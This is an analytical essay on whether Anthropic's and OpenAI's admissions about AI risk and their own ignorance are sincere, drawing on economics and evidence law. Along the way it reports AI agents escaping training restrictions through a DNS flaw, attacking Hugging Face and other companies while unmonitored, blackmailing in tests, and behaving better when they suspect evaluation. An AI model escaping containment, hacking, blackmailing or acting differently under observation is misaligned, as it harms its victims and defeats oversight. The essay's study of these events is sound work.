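| AI agents acting on their own | Within six to 12 months, AI could lead a swarm able to take over the internet | "There is a risk" of harmful actions "at scale"; no date |
| Ignorance of how models work | "Basically unacceptable", in *The Urgency of Interpretability* | The ability to measure alignment "may decline" |

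Mowshowitz's comparison depends on which of Anthropic's other statements one chooses. In its August *Risk Report*, the company rated the expected harm from known misalignment as low and called severe hidden misalignment throughout a model "very unlikely". The prospectus looks gloomy by comparison. The two documents needn't conflict, because the report assesses specific existing models, while the prospectus also covers whatever Anthropic may build while investors hold its shares.

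Anthropic left Amodei's probability and his deadline out of the prospectus, though both were already public, and used vaguer language instead. It opened the filing with AI's benefits, including faster economic growth, cures for major diseases and a transformation greater than industrialisation, and mostly promoted those benefits. This counts against Serazio's argument that deadly danger makes a good sales pitch. If Anthropic thought that the threat of extinction attracted investors, it would have had good reason to print Amodei's probability and deadline.

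The evidence isn't decisive, because lawyers had their own reasons to be vague. Mentioning a danger makes a company safer if shareholders sue, but admitting that it believes in the danger makes it less safe if people injured by its models sue. "Concerns have been raised" warns investors without giving a plaintiff an admission to quote. The phrase is also easy to prove, since employees such as Evan Hubinger have raised these concerns in public, whereas no one could show a court how Amodei arrived at 10% to 25%. Careful drafting would produce the same long, hedged text whether the company was frightened, indifferent or cynical. Mowshowitz is right that the danger sounds smaller in the filing, but this doesn't establish that Anthropic meant to reassure anyone.

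Amodei has also been evasive on television, where lawyers don't write his answers. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), describes a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei began talking about what Coxon had meant, and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". He may have been thinking about what lawyers would advise even then, because a company preparing to sell shares has to be careful about what its executives say in public. But he gave his warning about swarms the same month, so the lawyers evidently hadn't told him to avoid frightening subjects altogether.

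Critics can make a narrower argument that fits the filing better, which is that frightening abilities may help sales even if the prospect of extinction hurts them. An AI that could take over the internet is obviously powerful, and Anthropic does tell investors that its best models could give meaningful help to people making chemical or biological weapons. The founders write in the prospectus, in a letter Ortutay quotes, that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". Ortutay concludes that enormous risk combined with enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's "main selling point". The prospectus also presents self-improving AI to investors as both a hazard and a reason to buy. Mowshowitz says this is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails at it.

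### The share price

Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November, adding third-quarter results and new text on AI safety (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Demand for the shares was strong, and the company priced them at $83, above its earlier range of $70 to $78 (Ingram, 2026, *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*). On 19 November the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. Direct Message News wrote that Anthropic had warned of existential risks and investors had bought $81 billion of its shares "anyway".

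The price doesn't show whether the warnings helped, whether nobody believed them, or whether investors believed them and bought for other reasons. The first day's rise was not unusual either. Banks tend to set the offer price a little low, and in Ritter's long-running figures the average American offering since 1980 has risen by almost a fifth on its first day.

A risk of extinction also lowers the value of every investment by the same proportion, so it gives investors no reason to prefer a bond to a share. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that everyone dies and a 90% chance that a share will be worth $100. Ignoring interest, the share is worth 0.9 × $100 = $90 to her. A government bond that will pay $100 is also worth $90, because nobody will be around to collect if everyone dies. A smaller disaster that ruined Anthropic alone should lower its share price, but investors were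 weighing that against quarterly revenue of $17.0 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and $895.4 billion of commitments to pay for computing.

Most of the warnings were already known by October, and share prices respond mainly to new information about future earnings. People who feel sure what a price should be are also often wrong. Ro (2026), in *Some quick thoughts on Anthropic, mega IPOs, and ‘existential risks to humanity’*, recalls that commentators in June called SpaceX's offer price of $135 ridiculous. The shares were trading at about $148 in late October. Measuring how the warnings affected Anthropic's price would require comparing it with the price of an identical offering without them.

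## Whether the companies acted on what they admitted

A company that believes its own warnings should be willing to give up something because of them, such as money, time or its lead over a rival. If it gives up nothing, the charge of safety-washing looks stronger. Amodei's 2025 essay on interpretability is a useful test because he followed his admission with a list of what Anthropic would do and what he wanted everyone else to do.

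### What Amodei promised and what he asked for

Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down on interpretability" and aimed to reach the point where it "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, his only promise with a date. The company was also investing in interpretability start-ups. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the research, and invited academics, especially neuroscientists, to join it. He wanted governments to make companies publish their safety practices, but not to require interpretability tests, which he thought too immature. He also wanted export controls on advanced chips to keep China a year or two behind, so that democracies could use part of that lead to understand their models before building much more powerful ones.

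All of this would also help Anthropic commercially. Amodei said openly that Anthropic hoped interpretability would give it "a unique advantage" with customers who need explanations, such as lenders, who must give reasons for refusing a loan. Anthropic can use whatever other companies and universities publish. It already had a public safety policy, so a disclosure rule would be less of a burden to it than to more secretive competitors. Export controls would hold back Chinese developers. In early 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to go "toe to toe" with the leading American companies.

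Requests like these carry little risk, so they are weak evidence that Amodei believed his warning. He did take a risk over export controls. In January 2026, two months after the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, he compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

Anthropic's spending on interpretability is better evidence. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the work had "no commercial value" for about four years, and that Anthropic kept a team on it throughout and published the results. He also said that the company delayed its first version of Claude by roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. If so, Anthropic gave up a chance to release the first famous chatbot. Amodei was answering a question about whether the company's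 mission was just marketing, so he had good reason to pick flattering examples, but anyone can read the published research.

Dario Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and bet that a reliable "MRI for AI" would take five to ten years, or until 2030 to 2035. By his own forecasts, the models could arrive years before a good way of checking them. He found that prospect unacceptable, but he also wrote that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," and he didn't say that Anthropic would hold a model back until it could be checked.

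California has largely granted his request for disclosure rules. Its law SB 53 requires developers to publish how they manage risk, and OpenAI cited the law when it published a safety framework, according to CIO Dive.

### What interpretability has achieved

Researchers found a way to separate the concepts jumbled together in a model's neurons, using a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. It takes the list of neuron values *x* at some point in the model, converts it into a much longer list *f*, and then tries to rebuild *x* from *f*. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this total as small as possible:

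‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ|fᵢ|

The first term is the error in the rebuilt list, x̂. The second penalises every entry in *f* that isn't zero, and λ sets how heavily. To keep both terms small, the autoencoder has to describe *x* using only a few entries. Many of these entries, which researchers call features, correspond to ideas a person can name. Amodei mentions one for hedging or hesitating and another for "genres of music that express discontent".

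Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and learned to turn them up or down. When researchers turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. But Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million is at most 3% of them. He also expected there to be millions of circuits connecting features, and Anthropic had traced only a few. In a practical exercise, one team planted a fault in a model and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools.

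Anthropic later used such tools on a problem nobody had planted. When it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model often remarked that it was probably in a test. Researchers found features connected with this suspicion and suppressed them, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more, so its good results had partly depended on suspecting a test. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, cites this work in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as an influence on his team's change of direction. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer models thoroughly, and now prefers narrower tasks whose results it can check on today's models. This is less ambitious, but it may be the quicker route to Amodei's target, which was only to detect most problems.

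Anthropic's researchers do not sound close to that target. On the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website where it publishes its papers, the interpretability team writes of AI models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Axios reports that Evan Hubinger wrote on 1 September 2026 that checking models for misalignment "is starting to get really hard", and that keeping up would take new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability. In December Jack Lindsey wrote in the team's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Sonnet 4.5's training against blackmail had shown the same weakness. If training mostly fixes behaviour in the situations it covers, developers have a greater need for tools to find the remaining problems.

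Anthropic has less than a month to meet its target if "by 2027" means before the year starts, or about a year if it means before the year ends. The company told investors in October that its ability to measure alignment may decline, which is hard to reconcile with expecting to meet either deadline.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has twice paused some of its most valuable work. The table lists these pauses alongside other actions the leading companies took in the same weeks. METR, which appears in the table, is a non-profit that tests AI models and investigates their risks.

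| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI says it has paused parts of Astra's development |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a wider slowdown, including a two-week pause in some training |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 12 September | The four biggest AI companies endorse slower development |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
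| 22 September | METR publishes a summary of its pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |

X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) explains that the first announcement followed internal tests showing significant progress in coding and hacking. The slowdown of 18 August followed the attack on Hugging Face and gave OpenAI time to overhaul its research and training systems. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that the company would pause for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at practice tasks.

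OpenAI had already promised in its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy, that if a model reached the critical level of risk, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards (Fortune, 2026). It released Astra two days after concluding that the model had reached that level for hacking. OpenAI could have kept its promise if it had specified the standards by then, but OpenAI itself decided whether it had. It was also rewriting its safety rules at the time. Axios notes that most of them dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical, so they may well have needed revision. Still, a promise does little to restrain a company that can rewrite it when the time comes to keep it.

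The September pause was broader. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the escape to a configuration error. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), the flaw was in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and training restarted after 11 days. News outlets reported the restart on 23 and 24 October, about three weeks after it happened.

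Some of the changes have outlasted the pause. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI no longer lets its most advanced models use the internet during training. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI says that its strongest models continually test the containment and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

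These measures count against the charge that OpenAI's warnings change nothing. The lost time is less impressive, since 11 days is 3% of a year and OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by mid-November. Any company whose agents had just broken into another business would also have wanted to fix the leak, if only to avoid lawsuits. Training without the internet is a more persuasive sacrifice because it is a continuing handicap, which presumably makes it harder to train agents for work that customers will want them to do online.

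Anthropic initially saw no need for a pause like OpenAI's. According to Axios, it argued in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that by 25 September Anthropic too had reported slowing some of its reinforcement learning to improve safety. It released Claude Opus 5.5 at about the same time, soon after Amodei called for slower development.

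Neither company had consistently applied the safeguards it already had. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said in September that AI companies often run their newest models internally without safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies. Removing some safeguards makes sense in such a test, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. But this doesn't justify removing monitoring, and companies that had said for years that their models were unpredictable should have monitored them most closely when the other safeguards were off.

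Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outsiders test their monitoring, though not necessarily after their admissions. METR lists a three-week attempt to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring, published in March 2026, and a similar one at OpenAI, published in October. The testers found new weaknesses in both systems.

### What Anthropic knew and did not publish

Companies can also be candid or secretive about what they do know. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly, in its August *Risk Report*, that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. The private version was less definite. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that it gave a central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it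 seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR read the private version and calculated from one of its indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than describing the factor as less than two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

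METR then made its own estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for over 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

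The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on Anthropic's version have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their recorded scores, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

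METR's figure is not directly comparable with the one in Anthropic's August report, because METR compared the current pace of progress with that of an earlier period, whereas Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what it would be without AI. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of that increase, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without it, so AI made progress 2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation with METR's upper figure of three gives 2.1. Anthropic's "not yet" may therefore have been correct, but it left out how unsure the company was.

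Readers can't check much of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

That reason is plausible. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR had seen how much computing power Anthropic uses for each kind of training, how its unreleased models score and what it expects from future ones. Such information could help a competitor decide how to use its own computing power. Anyone who fears that AI is moving too fast should want to avoid speeding up other companies. But a company that cared only about its commercial lead would make the same redactions, so we can't tell from them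 which motive mattered more.

Anthropic's earlier dealings with METR suggest that it doesn't simply suppress criticism. In May, METR (2026) published its finding that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak survey. In October, Anthropic had the right to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but did neither.

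The company's reason doesn't explain the wording of the August report, though. A competitor can't train a better model by learning that the speed-up was "roughly two" instead of "not yet" two. The reason also doesn't explain why Anthropic kept the evidence from people who do not build AI. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but would have liked fewer redactions. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. A committee could read the evidence in private without helping OpenAI. Anthropic's response to a subpoena would test its reason better than anything it has published so far.

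Secrecy also harms safety. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued in September that outside scientists should be able to read an evaluator's evidence and form their own views. She wrote that companies mostly learn about each other's safety methods from what they publish, because sharing details privately is socially and legally hard. Some of what Anthropic withheld might therefore have helped a rival improve its safety as well as speed up its work. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, which makes it more important for other experts to see it.

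The conclusions alone had some effect. After reading them, Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended share filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, "based on what we expect from future models" more than on current ones. Press summaries were less exact. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says that Anthropic is developing its AI about twice as fast as a year ago, without mentioning that METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks.

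### Spending on safety

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish the share of its budget that it spends on safety. The nearest recent figure is for the computing power OpenAI uses to monitor its models, which is separate from work on understanding them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing OpenAI needs during development, and describes this as a fifth of a computing cluster. The share would be closer to one-sixth, because the 20% is added on top of the development computing. That is still a substantial cost, and OpenAI said it would not pass it on directly to customers.

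In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to give a new team, working on how to control AI more capable than people, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The team's co-leader Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, complaining that it had struggled to get computing power, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount. A new promise from OpenAI to devote a given share of its resources to safety would therefore need some outside check.

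Outside evaluators are much smaller than the AI companies. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or about $185 million a day, so it took in $71 million in less than ten hours.

To publish a figure, the companies would have to decide what counts as safety spending. A tool that finds hidden deception in a model might also help a bank explain why it refused a mortgage, so Anthropic could record the tool's cost under either safety research or product development.

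## How to judge what a particular statement is doing

An executive's remark can be both a warning and marketing, though people who ask which it is usually assume otherwise. They confuse the speaker's motive (why they said it) with the remark's function (what saying it does for the speaker, intended or not).

Two interviews that Altman gave Axios in September 2026, published four days apart, show the difference. In the first he said that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". In the second he called this the best time in the world to start a company, because Astra gives anyone "genius-level employees in every area of expertise". The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI* concludes that neither claim is false and that OpenAI needs people to believe both. The optimism is a response to growing public hostility to AI. The warning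 presents OpenAI as responsible soon after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and legislators find it harder to act against a company that warns about its own products. This explains how the statements serve OpenAI, but Altman may still have meant every word.

An observer can often work out what purpose a statement serves by asking who benefits from it. The speaker's motive is harder to establish, but economists and lawyers have long had to decide how far to trust people with something to gain.

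### What cheap talk can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can convey some information even when the speaker and the listener want different things. In the paper's model, a speaker who knows the facts sends a message to a listener, who then takes an action that affects them both.

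Here is an example with invented numbers. A company knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the public considers every value equally likely. The public wants its level of precaution to match the danger. The company gains from some extra alarm, so it wants people to react as if the danger were 0.1 higher than it is. It can't credibly announce an exact figure. If people believed such figures, a company whose model was at 0.5 would say 0.6, people would learn to subtract 0.1, and the company would then say 0.7.

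But the company can credibly use two words, "low" for anything below 0.3 and "high" for anything above. People who hear "low" assume the middle of that range, 0.15, and people who hear "high" assume 0.65. A company whose model rates 0.2 would like a reaction of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "low". With a bias of *b*, the boundary between the two words is

boundary = ½ − 2b

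When *b* reaches 0.25, the boundary reaches zero and the company's words convey nothing. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains that, at the extremes, a speaker can convey everything if both sides want the same thing, but listeners are no better off for hearing the speaker if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

If the company instead wants people to react as if the danger were 0.1 lower, the boundary moves to 0.7 and "high" implies a danger of 0.85. The same warning should therefore alarm people more when it comes from a company that would prefer to play the danger down. Critics such as Serazio think AI companies gain from alarm, while defenders of the admissions think the companies lose by it, so the two camps draw different conclusions from the same words. A company may also want to play the danger up to investors and down to hospitals and banks. Whichever way a company leans,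 the model suggests that a precise figure nobody can check, such as Amodei's 10% to 25% chance of extinction, should be read as little more than "high".

Few public statements are pure cheap talk. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, where a speaker can lie freely, to communication where a speaker can stay silent but can't lie. Duke University's *Cheap talk* (2025), a set of lecture slides, applies this to companies. The penalty for lying is severe in a report that outsiders can verify, such as the notice an American company files after a major event. It may be lighter in an earnings forecast, because the law partly protects forecasts. Altman's post that no one fully understands the consequences of AI is close to cheap talk, since nobody could prove it false. A published test result is nearer the other end, because other researchers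 can try to reproduce it, but a company can still mislead people by choosing which accurate results to publish.

### Costs that an insincere speaker would avoid

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained when an action reveals more than talk does. Suppose some workers produce 2 and others produce 1, and employers can't tell them apart. Employers pay 2 to anyone with a certain qualification and 1 to everybody else. For the better workers, the effort of earning the qualification is as bad as losing 0.75 in wages. For the others, it is as bad as losing 1.5. Since the qualification raises wages by 1, only the better workers will earn it. It therefore identifies them even if they learned nothing useful from it.

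An expensive act is informative only if someone insincere would find it less worthwhile than someone sincere. Suppose, again with invented figures, that delaying a model by a month costs any company $500 million in sales and earns it public trust worth $400 million. A company that doesn't believe its own warnings would lose $100 million overall, so it wouldn't delay. A company that believes them also values the reduction in danger, say at $200 million, so it would come out $100 million ahead and would delay. If the trust were worth $600 million, both would delay, and the public couldn't tell from the delay which company believed its warnings.

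The harm to the company also has to come from the statement in question. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let it be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends. The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic means what it says about surveillance and weapons, but weak evidence that it is candid about how well it understands Claude.

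American courts apply a related idea. They normally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement that somebody offers as proof of what it asserts. The Federal Rules of Evidence make an exception for statements against interest. The speaker must be unavailable to testify, and the statement must have been so damaging to the speaker, for instance by exposing them to a lawsuit, that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. (California does not need this exception to use OpenAI's statements, because a party's own words are generally admissible against it.)

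The Supreme Court narrowed the exception in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car that Reginald Harris was driving. Harris admitted his own part but said the drugs belonged to Fredel Williamson, then refused to testify at Williamson's trial. The Court held that the exception covers only the parts of a confession that harm the speaker, because a good way to lie is to mix falsehood with truth. Similarly, when an executive admits ignorance and claims great capability in the same sentence, the admission does not make the claim more believable.

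The exception is harder to apply to talk of danger, because people disagree about what is in a company's interest. A company that tells investors its safeguards have failed damages itself with almost any audience. But saying that AI might take over the internet could hurt a company in court and also help it raise money.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine these judgements. It multiplies the odds that a company is candid by how much more likely a candid company is to make the statement than a promotional one:

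new odds = old odds × P(statement if candid) ÷ P(statement if promotional)

The figures in this example are invented. An observer initially thinks a company is equally likely to be candid or promotional, so the odds of candour are 1 to 1. A candid company says "we do not understand our models" 90% of the time. A promotional company says it 60% of the time, because it is true and saying it does the company no harm. Hearing the statement raises the odds of candour to 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60%.

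Suppose the company instead publishes a specific and damaging disclosure, such as a failed safety test with the figures. Candid companies do this 50% of the time and promotional ones 10%, so the odds that the company is candid rise to 5 to 1, or 83%. The disclosure is much stronger evidence of candor than the bare statement, even though candid companies make it less often, because promotional companies rarely make it.

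If a company never makes even the bare statement, the odds fall to 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 1 to 4. Silence is therefore a bad sign, even though making the statement reveals little about a company.

An observer who hears both statements can multiply the two ratios to get 7.5 to 1 only if the statements are independent, meaning that among candid companies, and among promotional ones, making one statement doesn't change the chance of making the other. If every company that publishes a damaging disclosure introduces it with the bare statement, the chance of hearing both is the chance of the disclosure, which is 50% for candid companies and 10% for promotional ones, so the odds remain 5 to 1. If an executive says "we do not understand our models" in ten speeches, multiplying by 1.5 each time gives odds of about 58 to 1, although the executive may only be repeating a line that audiences liked.

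If damaging disclosures began to earn trust, promotional companies would publish more of them. Once they did so 40% of the time, the ratio would fall from 5 to 1.25. Observers can also reasonably start from different odds, and even with a ratio of 5, a sceptic who starts at 1 to 4 reaches only 5 to 4.

The calculation is about whether the company is candid, not whether its statement is true. Real companies are presumably a mixture of the two kinds, so the result is more useful for deciding how much weight to give a statement than for judging the company.

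### Why a drug label alarms nobody

The label of Provigil, a drug that helps people stay awake, contains an admission as stark as Amodei's: "The mechanism(s) through which modafinil promotes wakefulness is unknown." Zittrain (2022) quotes it in *Intellectual Debt* to introduce the term in his title, which describes what society takes on when it uses answers that nobody can explain. Yet people don't accuse the manufacturer of trying to make the drug seem mysterious or of preparing an excuse.

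American rules require manufacturers to state on a drug's label when its mechanism is unknown. Candid and promotional manufacturers therefore include this statement equally often, so readers can't use it to tell them apart. The statement is harmless because patients rely on the approval process. Before selling the drug, the manufacturer had to show in controlled trials that it kept people awake and was acceptably safe, and a regulator decided whether the evidence was good enough.

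American law does not require comparable trials for language models. When a developer says it doesn't know how its model works, people still need to know whether the model is safe to use, and they mostly depend on the developer to tell them.

Even if the law required trials for AI, they would be less reassuring than drug trials. A drug is approved for a few uses, whereas people use a chatbot for almost anything. Unlike a drug, an AI model may also behave better when it suspects a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved somewhat more when researchers suppressed its suspicion that it was being tested.

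Drug interactions add to the problem. Zittrain notes that as drugs with unknown mechanisms multiply, the number of tests needed to catch harmful combinations grows exponentially. Ten drugs can be combined in 1,013 different groups of two or more. Doctors discover many interactions only after the drugs are on sale.

In his example from software, two Amazon sellers listed the same used biology book in 2011. One seller set its price at 99.83% of the other's, and the other set its price at 127.059% of the first's. Either rule could make sense alone, but together they raised the price by about 27% each round. By the time a biologist noticed, the cheaper copy cost more than $1.7 million. Nobody would have found the fault by testing either rule separately. A developer can face the same difficulty when many AI agents work together, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face.

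### What exactly is unknown

These ideas suggest six tests for judging an admission of ignorance. A company can fake a good result on any of them, and an observer can misread an honest statement.

**Is the ignorance specific?** Altman posted that no one fully understands the consequences of AI. On the same day, his company OpenAI wrote that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". The second statement is much more precise, and outsiders with access to the model could test it. An equally precise admission of ignorance would name a behaviour that OpenAI could not predict or a risk it could not test for.

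A company can fake candor by giving plenty of detail about a fault it has already fixed, or by burying a serious admission among trivial ones. Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's prospectus closely, calls such documents mostly repetitive boilerplate, but adds that "the parts that count still count". It is also a mistake to treat every vague statement as evasive, because someone asked on stage about a question nobody has studied may have nothing more precise to say.

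**Is it ignorance or secrecy?** If somebody at the company could look up the answer, the company is keeping a secret. But a company can also create its own ignorance. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* that OpenAI used the design to make the model more efficient, so the company may have accepted reasoning that is harder to follow in return for lower costs.

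Senator Richard Blumenthal made a related complaint in a letter to Altman on 9 September, citing reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its agents' failures and that changes to Astra had made it "even less auditable" (Blumenthal, 2026). His evidence was secondhand, and OpenAI's chief scientist disputed that the architecture was to blame for the decline in monitoring. But if a company did keep auditors out, it could not fairly use the excuse later that nobody knew why its agents had misbehaved.

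The easiest way to fake ignorance is never to run the test, so that there is no answer to look up. Observers can also be too quick to condemn secrecy, since publishing the details of a new hacking method would help criminals. Zittrain suggests that companies could instead deposit hidden datasets and algorithms with academics, who could study them without the company having to publish everything.

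### Boasts and audiences

**Does the speaker pair the admission with a boast?** Altman spoke of "unknown waters" and said in the same interview that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). He asked people to take the company's word for it, which makes the claim very weak evidence.

Some warnings must include a claim of capability, because the capability is the danger. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) begins by calling Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" and goes on to describe its critical hacking ability. Readers need only the second claim to understand the warning. A reasonable way to tell a boast from a necessary claim is to cross out the claim and see whether the warning still makes sense.

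A company can avoid this test by making the admission and the boast separately. Altman posted his admission on 1 September, and two days later OpenAI launched Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios reports. Someone who saw only the post would have missed the louder boast. Conversely, a reporter may quote side by side two remarks that the speaker made an hour apart.

**Do buyers, regulators and courts hear the same thing?** Altman's two September interviews differ in emphasis, but he gave them to the same reporter, so anyone could compare them. It would be worse if a company told customers its product was reliable but told regulators it could not predict what the product would do. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October allege something close to this.

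Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's "willingness to pay real costs for safety". The second is surprising because a company engaged in safety-washing would probably exaggerate that willingness. If he is right, Anthropic thinks a reputation for sacrifice appeals more to the public than to investors, which is a reason to check its public promises against what it tells shareholders.

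A company can pass this test by repeating the same empty caveat to everyone. It can also fail for innocent reasons, because a judge, a hospital and a newspaper reader need different details, and lawyers write some of the documents.

### Cost and action

**Does the speaker give up anything by making the statement?** Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) adds that he was 27 and left the AI industry altogether, so he presumably also gave up years of very high pay. Few executives have given up anything comparable to admit ignorance.

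Some apparent sacrifices benefit the company that makes them. OpenAI initially limited Astra to businesses so that they could fix their security flaws, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). That delayed sales to everyone else, but it also suggested to the public that the model was too powerful for general release, and businesses are valuable customers. OpenAI also claimed that Astra beat Anthropic's best models, according to the same report. Observers can also be wrong to dismiss a statement because the speaker sacrificed nothing by making it. Even a real sacrifice shows only that the speaker believes the statement.

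**Does action follow?** Altman told Axios in early September, "I suspect that from here on, we are going to be paced by" progress on safety. "I suspect" makes this a prediction, which he could get wrong without breaking his word, although The Next Web treats it as a promise to release models more slowly than OpenAI could. OpenAI did pause its most advanced training later that month, but an agent's escape explains the pause at least as well as anything Altman had said.

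According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it will let outside evaluators into the company but will slow down only if the whole industry does. That condition may be sincere, but it is also convenient, because Anthropic never has to slow down as long as one rival refuses to. Letting evaluators in is a better test of its sincerity, since Anthropic can do that without waiting for anyone.

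Companies can also present plans they already had as a response to danger. Ortutay notes that Anthropic presents its share offering as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. If that counts as action, every company will pass this test. Commitments are easier to judge when a company has said in advance what it will do, by when, and who will check.

### Four statements compared

The table applies the tests to Amodei's 2025 sentence about not understanding "our own AI creations", Altman's post of 1 September 2026, the system card that reported Claude Opus 4's blackmail, and Anthropic's prospectus.

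| Test | Amodei's sentence | Altman's post | Opus 4 system card | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
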